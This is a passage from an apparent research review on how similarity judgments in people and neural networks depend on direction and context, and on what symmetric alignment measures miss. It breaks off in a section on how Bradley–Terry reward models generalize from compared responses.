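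A model could exploit this without any change in what it treats as similar. Let q be the query's vector, and suppose that A_c is the table qqᵀ. The formula then becomes

xᵢᵀqqᵀxⱼ = (xᵢ · q) × (xⱼ · q)

This is just the product of each picture's similarity to the query. If the dog's similarity to the deer is 0.9, the cart's 0.6 and the canoe's 0.1, the dog and the cart have the highest product (0.54), and the system rejects the canoe because it is least like the deer. The layer that produces A_c can learn this table. All the similarities to the query could stay fixed, as they do in an ordinary image model.

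Much of the gain might therefore come from telling the model what question people had been answering. A baseline for checking this would be measuring each picture's fixed similarity to the query and rejecting the least similar one. Attarian and colleagues' study of bird photographs scored pictures against a query in roughly this way. Born and colleagues report no such baseline, so we can't tell from their figures whether the gain comes from context-dependent similarity or from ordinary similarity to one more picture.

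The conversion to trios also assumes that two pictures similar to the query are similar to each other, a limitation that Born and colleagues acknowledge. Someone given a horse-drawn cart as the query might choose a horse and a wagon, and reject a cow. The cow would then be recorded as the odd one out of the three, although a horse is surely more like a cow than like a wagon. Asking people directly for the odd one out, with different context pictures in view, would be a cleaner experiment.

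In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) instead varied the context in which people rated the similarity of medical pathology images and household objects, then trained image models on the ratings from each context. The models' performance differed widely between contexts. The conference abstract gives no figures, and a model could do better with one set of ratings just because people answered more consistently. Daggett and colleagues also warn that performance alone may be a poor measure of alignment. Still, a model trained on ratings from one context may learn how much each feature mattered to people there and apply the same weighting everywhere.

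### Similarity under a stated condition

A simpler way to supply context is to state the respect in which two things should be compared. In the *C-STS* benchmark (2023), people rated how similar each pair of sentences was under two different conditions. For example, "a man plays the guitar on a stage" and "a woman plays the violin on a stage" are very similar with respect to the place, but less similar with respect to the instrument. The language models of 2023 did poorly on the benchmark.

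Some of that failure was due to the benchmark. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) found faults in its annotations, including conditions with only two possible answers, which don't fit a five-point scale. In *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala used language models to correct the conditions and ratings. Training on the corrected data improved a model's rank correlation with the ratings by 5.4%. Low scores on the original version are therefore weak evidence that a model can't follow a condition, and we can infer little from them about the models of late 2026.

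*Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* also turned each condition into a question, had a language model answer it for both sentences, and trained models on the answers, which improved results considerably. This is close to what Goodman would have advised, because it compares specific answers, such as "guitar" and "violin", instead of the sentences overall. The method still relies on similarity, because someone has to decide how alike a guitar and a violin are.

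Researchers have built conditional similarity measures for images too. In an example from *FocalLens* (2025), the query is a goose on a grassy field and the condition is the background. The standard image model CLIP returned geese on water, while the conditional version returned pictures with grassy backgrounds. *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) gets condition-specific vectors without further training, by prompting a model to describe the picture's condition in one word. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) scores two pictures of cars as alike in colour and camera distance but unlike in roof style. Once the condition is fixed, these methods generally compare vectors by cosine similarity, so the score is the same in both directions.

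Prompts can also make a similarity score depend on whether the images meet separate conditions. One prompt in *PairBench* (2025) instructed models to rate two images from 1 to 10, but to give identical images only a moderate score if they failed to meet the conditions. A model that follows this prompt will rate some images as less than fully similar to themselves.

These benchmarks test whether a model can use a respect that someone else has chosen, whereas Tversky claimed that people choose the respects themselves, based on the items in view. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asks models how similar two items are without specifying a respect, but it asks about only one pair at a time. Adding a condition that also shows a third item, which the question doesn't mention, would test diagnosticity.

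### A ranking test for language models

No published study appears to have tested diagnosticity in a language model. Uprety and colleagues varied only the order of two countries, although their title refers to "context effects". The nearest parallel is a study of shopping, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which gave twelve models product choices with cues that lead people to care more about quality or about price. The cues changed how often every model chose each product, but only a quarter of the combinations of model and cue showed the predicted change in sensitivity to the products' features. A shift in a model's choices is therefore poor evidence that context has changed how much weight the model gives each feature.

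A direct test could use descriptions of invented birds. The target bird has no crest, one option has a red crest, and another has a blue crest. The third option has a blue crest in half of the prompts and a red crest in the rest. In separate conversations, the model should sort the four birds into pairs and then rank the three options by similarity to the target. The sorting is needed because the theory predicts an effect only if the third option changes the grouping.

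The added option and one of the original options must share a feature that the target lacks. "Apple" would therefore be a poor target for the options "orange" and "android." Adding "banana" draws attention to a feature that apples also have, which could make "orange" seem closer to "apple" instead of more distant.

With invented percentages, the possible results look like this. The choices are for the original red-crested bird, the original blue-crested bird and the extra bird, in that order:

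| Explanation | Choices with extra blue crest | Choices with extra red crest | Red ranked above blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed similarities and a softmax | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 50% in both |
| Substitution only | 50, 25, 25 | 25, 50, 25 | 50% in both |
| Diagnosticity as well | 60, 20, 20 | 20, 60, 20 | 60%, then 40% |

An attraction effect would move the rankings the other way, for instance to 40% and then 60%. Rankings without an extra bird would show whether an extra bird with a blue crest had raised the red-crested bird's ranking or one with a red crest had lowered it.

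As with ratings of countries, researchers should vary the order of the options and use the model's probabilities where they can. A study would need nearly 1,600 rankings with each kind of extra bird to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five points, which is close to the combined figure for faces in people. These rankings should come from many sets of birds and other items, because asking about the same four birds 1,600 times would show only how the model treats those four.

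## Whether similarity is constrained enough to support generalization

If judged similarity changes with the options shown, it may be too loosely constrained to explain how people and models apply what they have learned to new cases. Goodman thought it was, since any two things are alike in countless ways. Whether he was right depends partly on whether different people, and separately trained networks, give weight to the same similarities. It also depends on whether changing the weight a learner gives to each similarity changes how it generalizes.

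### Agreement about unrelated words

People have the least information to guide a comparison when the items have almost nothing in common. In the remote triad task, they see three randomly chosen words, such as "hyena", "radish" and "somersault", and pick the two that are most related. *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* (De Deyne, 2024) reanalysed the choices of 40 fluent English speakers for 100 triads made from 300 nouns. The words in each triad were about equally common and equally concrete, and none was a direct associate of another in word-association datasets.

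People's choices were still consistent. The split-half reliability was above 0.90, so the choices of one half of the group closely predicted those of the other half. Individuals could still have disagreed often. If all 40 people judged every triad, a reliability of 0.90 would require two people picked at random to choose the same pair only about half the time, compared with a third of the time by chance.

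De Deyne then had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 20 how related each pair was, presenting the words of every triad in all six orders. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the proportions of people who chose each pair. Word2vec had reached only 0.52 on the same triads. GPT-4 did no better on triads from a single category, such as three fruits or three emotions, with correlations of 0.81 for concrete words and 0.77 for abstract ones.

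De Deyne concludes that these results refute strong claims that similarity is too flexible. The results show that people's judgments of weakly related things aren't arbitrary. But Goodman accepted that people often have a particular respect in mind when they compare things, and the results fit that view too. The instructions asked about relatedness in a broad sense, and two things can be related without being alike. For "clown", "rabbit" and "finger", GPT-4 linked the clown to the rabbit through a magic show where a clown pulls a rabbit out of a hat. That is a specific relation, and the next triad needs a different one. In an earlier Dutch version of the task, people who explained their choices also mostly mentioned themes or situations that connected the words.

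People may agree about such relations because they share a language and a culture. A network built from people's word associations predicted the same choices with a correlation of 0.76 by following chains of associations, even though no two words in a triad were directly linked. Shared knowledge of which things go together could therefore explain much of the agreement.

### Shared neighbourhoods in separately trained networks

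Linhardt and colleagues found that even small language models' internal vectors can match people's choices. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even if one learns from images and another from text, because all of them are converging on the same statistical model of reality.

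*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network size had inflated some of the evidence. Larger networks usually have longer vectors, and when there are few test items, some common measures give longer vectors a higher similarity score even if their numbers are random. Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a high score.

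To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the test items so that each image was paired with the wrong text, then recalculated the score, including the search for the best layers. They repeated this many times to find the threshold τ that shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and any score below the threshold counts as zero. Suppose two small networks score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and two large ones score 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40. Both calibrated scores are 0.25, so the large networks are no more alike than the small ones.

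Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Before calibration, a standard measure of the overall arrangement of the items (linear CKA) correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size.

Agreement about neighbours held up much better. It was measured as the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both networks, which would be about 1% for unrelated networks. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. As capability rose, items' nearest neighbours became more alike across networks, but the distances between items did not, even at close range.

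Sharing nearest neighbours is still a substantial constraint. If every grouping of the items counted equally, as in the ugly duckling theorem, no item would have nearest neighbours. Two networks with shared neighbours will generalize alike if each gives a new item the label of the items closest to it. But Shepard's law also requires distances, and shared neighbours do little to determine how far apart broad categories such as animals and tools should be.

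The agreement may also come from the training data. People took the photographs and wrote the texts, and some of the vision models had learned from images with captions. Two networks could therefore end up with the same neighbours because the same things occur together in their data.

### Changing similarities to fit human judgments

Testing whether similarity affects generalization requires changing similarity. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) did this with image models in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, using odd-one-out choices that people had made for the THINGS collection. They learned a table of weights, W, and a list of constants, b, that turn each image's vector x into Wx + b. In the first version, they chose W and b mainly to reproduce people's choices. In the second, they also penalized changes in which images were close together.

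The results for one version of the image model CLIP are below. The few-shot figure is the average accuracy of a simple classifier that learned each category from five labelled images. In anomaly detection, the model has to recognize images that don't belong to a given category, and chance is 50%.

| Measure | Original vectors | Fitted to people | Fitted to people, neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
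| Match with people's odd-one-out choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Few-shot accuracy | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

The two fitted versions match people's choices equally well, but their few-shot accuracy differs by 22 points. The first version lost much of the fine detail, with only 12.2% of images keeping their closest neighbour, compared with 76.3% in the second. Trios of random objects mostly test broad distinctions, such as animals against tools, so a model can match people on them and still confuse one kind of dog with another. Agreement with human similarity judgments therefore does not guarantee good generalization.

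The gains from the second version were largest where broad categories mattered. On Entity-13, which tests each category on subtypes absent from the examples, accuracy rose from 65.34% to 71.94%. On the 100 narrower categories of CIFAR-100, it rose only from 72.22% to 73.03%. Models trained only to classify ImageNet pictures gained little outside Entity-13 and a similar dataset.

These results are good evidence that weights affect generalization, because multiplying a vector by a fixed table only makes some differences between images larger and others smaller, without adding information about the image. A classifier with few examples relies on the larger differences, just as doubling the colour values in the swan example made what was learned about one white bird carry over to the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted W to false data in which the odd one out was never the object people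 had chosen. This either left the vectors unchanged or made performance substantially worse.

A larger study, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*, retrained whole networks:

1. They fitted the vectors of a strong image model, the teacher, to the THINGS choices. Its match with people rose from 44.24% to 61.7%, where about 66.7% is the most that people's own consistency allows.
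2. They sorted ImageNet pictures into clusters by the teacher's vectors and made ten million trios, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. They trained other image models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's similarities for these trios.

With a single labelled example per category, the students were more accurate than before in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They also improved on tests where the training pictures show one kind of category member, such as Dalmatians, and the test pictures show another, such as poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

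But the students could have improved just by learning from a stronger model. In the preprint of the same title, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure with a teacher they had not fitted to human choices, and most of the gain in one-example accuracy remained. The human-aligned teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage. For one student, the match with people's choices rose from 34.92% to 47.47% with the unaligned teacher and to 60.45% with the aligned one. Using human judgments thus made the students' similarities much more human-like but only slightly improved how well they learned new categories.

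Other results in the preprint fit this conclusion. A network trained from scratch on the teacher's similarities learned the broad arrangement but not enough of the detail. It did almost as well as the other students when the test pictures showed new members of broad categories. But with one example for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it reached about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a pretrained model of the same size.

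### When the cosine is arbitrary

In these experiments, a new classifier had to use the vectors it was given. In other systems, a second set of vectors can compensate for any stretching of the first, so cosine similarity may be unrelated to what the system does.

Suppose a model predicts people's film ratings from the dot product of a viewer's vector and a film's vector. One film is (1, 1), another is (1, −1), and the viewer is (2, 1). The predicted ratings are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we triple the first entry of every film's vector and divide the first entry of every viewer's vector by three, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the viewer becomes (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. If we instead divide the films' first entries by three and triple the viewers', the cosine is −0.8. All three versions of the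 model predict the same ratings for every viewer, but judged by cosine, the two films are unrelated in the first, very similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third.

Harald Steck and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can leave this choice open. They studied linear models of roughly this kind, which developers train with a penalty on large numbers to prevent overfitting. One penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, so all the rescaled versions are equally good under it. Another applies to each set separately and determines the cosines, but they then depend partly on the developer's choice of penalty.

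The proof covers linear models, so it doesn't show that cosines are arbitrary in a large language model. It also doesn't rule out every measure of similarity. For example, two films could count as similar if the model predicts similar ratings for them across all viewers, and rescaling wouldn't affect that. But this measure summarizes the model's predictions, so using it to explain those predictions would be circular. Anyone who explains a model's behaviour by cosines therefore needs evidence that the rest of the model depends on them.

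### Generalization along one direction

Overall similarity can fail to explain generalization even when the cosine is well defined. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) studied 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe, a simple classifier, subtracts the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from the average vector of grammatical ones. It classifies a new sentence as grammatical if the sentence's vector has a positive dot product with this difference.

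They fitted each probe to sentences that tested one point of grammar, such as "these dogs like to jump" against "these dogs likes to jump", and then tried it on sentences that tested other points. The 40 sets of sentences gave 1,600 combinations. A probe succeeded if it did clearly better than probes fitted to shuffled labels. Probes that used the vector at the end of the sentence succeeded in 94% of combinations for Llama 3.1 8B and 8% for the smallest model.

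Li and Kim then checked whether the probes worked because the sets resembled each other. They compared sentence lengths, shared words and the average cosine between the sentences' vectors. All three were related to accuracy, so similarity did affect how well a probe transferred. But accuracy remained well above chance after they used a regression to remove these contributions. Leaving out tests on the same grammatical phenomenon reduced the success rate by only about 2% on average.

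A small example shows how a probe can generalize between dissimilar sentences. Let the first entry of a sentence's vector stand for its topic and the second for whether it is grammatical:

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with A | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | 1 | Grammatical |
| B | (−5, 1) | −0.92 | Grammatical |
| C | (5, −1) | 0.92 | Ungrammatical |

Generalizing from A by cosine similarity would group it with C, but the probe uses only the second entry, so it groups A with B. Goodman's diagnosis seems right here, because calling A and B alike adds nothing once we know that both are grammatical.

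A and B are close once all the weight is on the second entry, as Nosofsky's attention weights allow, and a defender of similarity could point this out. But the probe learned this weighting from sentences that Li and Kim had already labelled as grammatical or not, so the similarity was derived from the property.

The study is limited evidence against similarity. A regression on three measures removes only what those measures capture, and an average cosine between two sets of sentences is a crude measure of their similarity. The probe is also the researchers' own classifier. Its success shows that the models' vectors contain information about grammar, but the models may use that information differently when they write.

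### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Agreement between people and models shows that they weight things in similar ways, but not that similarity explains what they do. Suppose two language models have both read many stories in which clowns perform with rabbits. Both will represent the two words with similar vectors, and both may extend a new fact about clowns to rabbits. The stories could have caused both results, so the similarity of the vectors could predict the generalization without causing it. Changing the training texts wouldn't show whether similarity causes the generalization, because it would change both the similarities and the models' knowledge.

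A better experiment would change a network's similarities without changing its knowledge. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' *Nature* paper, an ordinary image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, and alignment moved them closer to other animals. Based on this example, researchers could make two versions of one network, with lizards near other animals in one and near plants in the other. They would have to check that simple classifiers could still detect the same properties from both versions, such as whether something is an animal or is green. Then they would teach both networks an invented label from five pictures of lizards.

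If similarity guides generalization, the first network should extend the label to dogs and the second should extend it to ferns. If the networks instead rely on a fixed property, such as being an animal, both should extend the label to dogs.

The outputs of a simple classifier on top of frozen vectors depend on dot products with the examples, so the outcome of the experiment follows largely from arithmetic. We would learn more from running it on a network that can rearrange its vectors as it learns, because that network could undo the change.

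Even if the label followed the lizards, a single property could be responsible, as when a network's output depends only on a bird's colour. Moving the lizards' vectors by the same distance in several directions would show whether only the direction for "animal" matters.

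## What symmetric, context-free measures miss when models are compared with people

Researchers can change a network's vectors but can't do the same in a person, so they usually compare the two by making a table of similarities for each and checking whether the tables agree. The standard procedures assume that A is as similar to B as B is to A, and that this similarity is the same in every context. A model can therefore get a perfect score and still differ from people in the ways Tversky described.

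### Comparing two tables of similarities

The best-known procedure is representational similarity analysis:

1. Choose some items and measure how similar each pair is for the first system, for instance by asking a person to rate them.
2. Do the same for the second system, for instance by taking cosines between a model's vectors.
3. Correlate the two lists of similarities, often using only their rank order.

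The procedure never matches one system's vectors to the other's, so it can compare a monkey's brain with a human's, or a person with a network. In the invented ratings below for three countries, the first number in each cell is the rating with the first country as the subject, and the second is with the order reversed.

| Pair | Person | Model X | Model Y (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea and China | 15, 13 | 13, 15 | 0.9 |
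| North Korea and Russia | 7, 5 | 5, 7 | 0.5 |
| China and Russia | 11, 9 | 9, 11 | 0.7 |

Averaging the two directions gives 14, 6 and 10 for both the person and Model X. Model Y's cosines have the same order and the same even spacing, so all three lists correlate perfectly. But the person judges North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea, Model X has the opposite asymmetry, and Model Y has none. With only three pairs, unrelated systems would also produce the same order one time in six, so real studies use many more items.

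The symmetry can enter at any step. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) measures human similarity judgments by having people arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together, and the distance between two pictures is the same in both directions. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) correlates only the entries above the diagonal of each table. This loses nothing if the tables are symmetric, but otherwise it discards one of the two directions for each pair. In the example, the remaining ratings (15, 7 and 11 for the person, 13, 5 and 9 for Model X) still correlate perfectly.

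Keeping all six ratings helps surprisingly little. The person's ratings then correlate 0.83 with Model X's and 0.96 with Model Y's, because ratings differ much more between pairs than between directions. To see the asymmetry, one has to subtract each pair's second rating from its first. The result for every pair is 2 for the person, −2 for Model X and 0 for Model Y.

Measuring similarity in only one context also hides differences. Suppose a person and a model compare Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and both rate Jamaica and Cuba as the most similar pair, followed by Cuba and Russia. Their rankings are identical. If the person is then asked about political similarity, they may put Cuba and Russia first, while the cosines between the model's stored vectors stay the same. Researchers can't detect this difference unless they ask about politics.

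In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend comparing systems with measures that give the same score whichever system comes first, at least when the aim is only to measure alignment. This convention is reasonable, and it doesn't require the similarities inside each system to be symmetric.

### What triplet scores can show

Triplet accuracy, which is used instead of the correlation, is the share of triplets on which a model's choice matches people's. Linhardt and colleagues scored the vectors of 32 language models this way, and the best model matched the human majority 82% of the time, as often as the average person did.

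A model can score the same as the average person but depart from the majority on different triplets. Suppose people are unanimous on half of the triplets and split 64 to 36 on the rest. The average person then matches the majority on 82% of them. A model that matched the majority on every divided triplet but on only 64% of the unanimous ones would also score 82%, although everyone would disagree with its errors. Linhardt and colleagues found some evidence of such a mismatch. There was only a weak correlation (below 0.4) between how clearly a model's vectors favoured one word and how strongly people agreed, and larger models did no better.

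In one triplet, most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer to "cat", while every model without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) chose "rat". I wouldn't call the models' choice an error, because cats and rats are both animals, while a meow is something a cat does. The task didn't specify which sort of similarity to use, so the score partly measures whether a model happens to use the same sort as most people.

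*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* covers more models but has further limitations. Each of its 77 models answered 35,000 anchored questions about 128 THINGS objects, such as a lion and a banjo. The researchers turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional map and compared it with a map based on 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices. A model's score was the share of variation in the human map that the model's map explained after rotation and rescaling. Instruction tuning was the best predictor of a high score. The number of parameters also predicted the score (a correlation of 0.45), but not once the analysis accounted for the models' other properties.

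Both maps represent objects as points, and the distance between two points is the same in both directions, so neither map can show an asymmetry. The models' answers could have revealed one, since an anchored question has a direction. But 128 objects form 341,376 trios, and if the study drew its anchors at random, only about 13 trios would have been tested with each of their three objects as the anchor. The same number of questions could have tested more than 11,000 trios this way.

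The effect of instruction tuning is also hard to interpret, because this study scored models' answers rather than their internal vectors. In Linhardt and colleagues' study, the instruction-tuned version of OpenELM 450M had vectors that matched the human majority 81% of the time, but none of its answers were valid. Instruction tuning might therefore raise scores just by teaching models to give valid answers. That is probably not the whole explanation, because instruction tuning also raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B's vectors from 66% to 79%.

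### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Scores are even harder to interpret when researchers first adjust each model's vectors to fit people's choices. The adjusted model usually predicts people better, but the best predictor may not be the model that represents things most as people do. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this by replacing people with a model, so that they knew the right answer.

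They began with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices from THINGS. For each model they learned a table of weights, W, that transforms its vectors, and took the dot product of two transformed vectors as the similarity S. The probability that someone rejects item a from a trio is then

P(a is the odd one out) = e^(S(b,c)/T) / [e^(S(a,b)/T) + e^(S(a,c)/T) + e^(S(b,c)/T)]

where T controls how variable the answers are. With Model Y's similarities and T = 0.2, the formula rejects Russia 67% of the time, North Korea 24% and China 9%. Both assumptions are visible here: S(b,c) equals S(c,b), and it has the same value whatever the third item is.

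The test itself, known as model recovery, had three steps:

1. Pick one fitted model as the source and generate artificial choices from its probabilities, with T set so that the choices are as variable as people's.
2. Fit all 20 models to these choices from scratch, including the source.
3. See which model best predicts artificial choices that were not used in the fitting.

If the method works, it should identify the model that generated the data. With a few thousand choices, it did so less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000, a more typical size for an experiment, less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it succeeded less than 80% of the time. It often picked one model, a version of CLIP, when another had generated the data. The method wasn't much better at identifying broad types of model. In a larger set of 30 models, it identified whether the source had learned from labelled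 images, unlabelled images or images with text 73.7% of the time.

The extra weights are a large part of the reason. Two models might describe birds by colour and size, where the first codes colour as 3 or −3 and size as 1 or −1, and the second does the opposite. Two birds of the same colour but different sizes then have a dot product of 9 − 1 = 8 in the first model and 1 − 9 = −8 in the second. A W that divides the colour entry by three and triples the size entry turns the first model into the second, so after fitting, both could make identical predictions. If Goodman was right that a claim of similarity depends on how much each property counts, then fitting W to people's answers removes much of what the comparison was supposed to test.

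Avitan and Golan's analysis fits this explanation. The more a source model's similarities had changed when it was originally fitted to people, the harder it was to recover. Reducing every model to 500 features, so that all had the same number of weights, didn't help. Restricting W made the source easier to identify but made the models worse at predicting people's choices.

Two systems can look identical or very different depending on how much freedom a measure has to reweight their neurons. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe two systems that encode the same two signals, one using 99% of its neurons for the first signal and the other using 99% for the second. A regression that can reweight the neurons rates the systems as identical, while representational similarity analysis rates them as very different. Less freedom seems to be better for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating Representational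 Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models and found that two measures without free weights tracked agreement in the models' classifications more closely than regression did.

Model recovery of nearly 80% is still far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 models, so a large gap between two fitted models is informative, but the order of the top few is not. The figures also come from a favourable case, in which the model that generated the data was always among the candidates. As Avitan and Golan point out, this isn't true with real people. All 20 candidates use the same symmetric formula, so comparing them can't show whether direction or context affects people's choices.

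### Measuring direction

The most direct remedy is to ask people and models each question in both orders and score the differences between orders separately, as in the example of the three countries. Researchers would first have to check that the human differences are reliable, by testing whether those in one half of the participants predict those in the other half. Since asymmetries in ratings are often weak, many existing sets of items might fail this check, and a model's low score on them would be uninformative.

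Anchored choices offer a second test. Victor and colleagues built an index based on the loop that no symmetric distance can produce. For each trio, the index uses the probabilities of the three choices that would make up the loop. The choices form a loop if all three probabilities are above one half or all three are below. Those are two of the eight possible patterns, so before seeing any data, the chance that a symmetric distance fits is 3/4.

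Suppose people answer each of three questions six times, and five of the six answers to each question go in the direction of the loop. If all probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that a symmetric distance fits falls to 18%. If the answers to one question instead go five to one against the loop, the chance is 94%. The index is the average logarithm of this chance over all trios, so it is 0 when the answers are perfectly compatible with symmetry and −0.29 when there are no data.

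Victor and colleagues tried the index on a few people's judgments of textures, faces and brightness. It was usually above −0.1, which corresponds to a chance of over 90%. For textures and faces, where people ranked eight images by their similarity to a ninth, this is evidence that the judgments were close to symmetric. The brightness result is less informative because that experiment used odd-one-out choices, whose frequencies can't form a loop within a trio. The index also misses asymmetries that come from the prominence of single items. All three systems in the country example would pass, although two of them have asymmetric ratings.

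Errors provide a third measure. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compares how people and image classifiers sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. It measures how many pairs of categories were confused more often in one direction than the other (breadth), the average difference in those pairs (strength), and an overall index of asymmetry.

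One number isn't enough to compare systems, because it can hide different patterns of asymmetry. Suppose there are three categories, and one system makes 6% errors in one direction and 2% in the other for every pair. A second system confuses only one pair, with 18% errors in one direction and 6% in the other. The systems are equally accurate and have the same overall index (0.89), but the first has three asymmetric pairs, each with a difference of 4 percentage points, and the second has one with a difference of 12.

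People's errors were more like the first system's. They were asymmetric for 71% of pairs, with an average difference of 4.2 points, compared with 54% and 14.1 points for the networks. Training networks on a mixture of distortions brought their overall index into the human range, but only 58% of their pairs were asymmetric, and their average difference, 2.5 points, was now smaller than people's. A comparison based on the overall index would have missed this.

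I put less weight on breadth than on strength. Caglar and colleagues count a pair as asymmetric if its two error rates differ at all, which will usually happen by chance even if the true rates are equal. Breadth may therefore mostly reflect how widely the errors are spread. But strong asymmetries can come from a bias towards one answer, as when a network answers "dog" whenever its confidence is low.

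Bakhtiari (2024) uses "representational asymmetry" in a different sense, to mean that a network or brain devotes more neurons to some features than to others. In one area of the monkey brain, for example, more neurons respond to the expanding motion seen when moving forward than to contracting motion. Bakhtiari suggests that a good model of the brain should have the same imbalances, and that measures of alignment should check for them. In a simulation where 70% of neurons preferred lines at 45 degrees, the distances between orientations were visibly distorted, so representational similarity analysis detects some of the imbalance. But it doesn't show whether an imbalance or something else made two tables of distances differ. The proposal concerns how much each feature counts, and cosine similarity is symmetric even for a strongly imbalanced set of vectors.

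### Choosing items and stating the respect

Avitan and Golan suggest choosing items on which the candidate models disagree, because many trios in a random set of millions get the same answer from every model. By the same reasoning, pairs that differ greatly in prominence are the best place to look for asymmetry, and trios like "apple", "orange" and "android" are the best place to look for an effect of topic. Avitan and Golan also suggest constraining the weights, for instance by not letting features cancel each other out.

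Studies should also state the respect in which they compare a model with people. "The model matches people at 82%" is incomplete in the way that Goodman thought "the train is moving" was. A fuller report would give the question people answered, the items they could see, the model's similarity function and the number of weights the researchers fitted. For "cat", "rat" and "meow", researchers could easily ask separately which word names a similar kind of thing to a cat and which is more closely associated with cats, and a model could do well on one question and badly on the other.

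### When a symmetric average is good enough

A defender of the usual measures can reply that averaging the two directions gives a useful approximation. Tversky allowed this, since he thought that symmetry holds in many situations and nearly holds in many others, and he objected only to treating it as a universal rule.

The reply is convincing for most comparisons of overall similarity. Suppose the ratings of a pair differ by one point between the two orders, about the difference found for countries, and the average ratings of different pairs have a standard deviation of four points. A model with no asymmetry could still reach a correlation of 0.99 with the full set of ratings. Noise in the ratings would lower the correlation far more. So if one model's correlation with people's ratings is 0.4 and another's is 0.7, asymmetry is very unlikely to explain the difference.

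The approximation does not help with questions about direction, such as whether a model mistakes wolves for dogs more often than dogs for wolves. Such differences averaged 14 points in the networks that Caglar and colleagues studied.

Averaging over contexts is riskier, because the pair that is most alike can change with the respect in which things are compared. If half of the people who judge "apple", "orange" and "android" have fruit in mind and half have operating systems in mind, their average will make "apple" about equally similar to the other two words, which is wrong for both groups. A model that reproduced this average exactly would get a perfect score without matching either group. Born and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their image model the context as an extra input. A single table of similarities is enough when the question already specifies how to compare the items,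 as it does when people rate how visually similar two rocks are.

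## How reward models generalize from compared responses

People who compare chatbot responses for AI developers usually say which response is better, without saying in what respect. A reward model has to extend their choices to responses that nobody has compared. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards, so if the reward model generalizes badly, the chatbot may learn to write badly. In a simple type of reward model, a comparison raises the rewards of exactly those new responses that resemble the chosen response in the features that set it apart from the rejected one.

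### The Bradley–Terry formula

The standard method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, gives every response a reward, r. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B)]

The Bradley–Terry formula, a softmax with two options, converts the rewards of two responses into the probability that people prefer one to the other. If response A's reward is 2 and response B's is 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The prediction is the same if the rewards are 12 and 11, because only the difference matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made more probable.

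Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, which encodes the prompt and response together as a vector, φ. The reward is the dot product of φ with a list of weights, w. Suppose that training changes only the weights and leaves the vectors alone. The effect of one comparison then follows in three steps:

1. The probability P that the model gives to the person's choice depends only on w · [φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)].
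2. A small training step changes w by η(1 − P)[φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)], where η is the step size. The change is larger when the model had considered the choice improbable.
3. The reward of a new response z is w · φ(z), so it changes by

Δr(z) = η(1 − P)[φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)] · φ(z)

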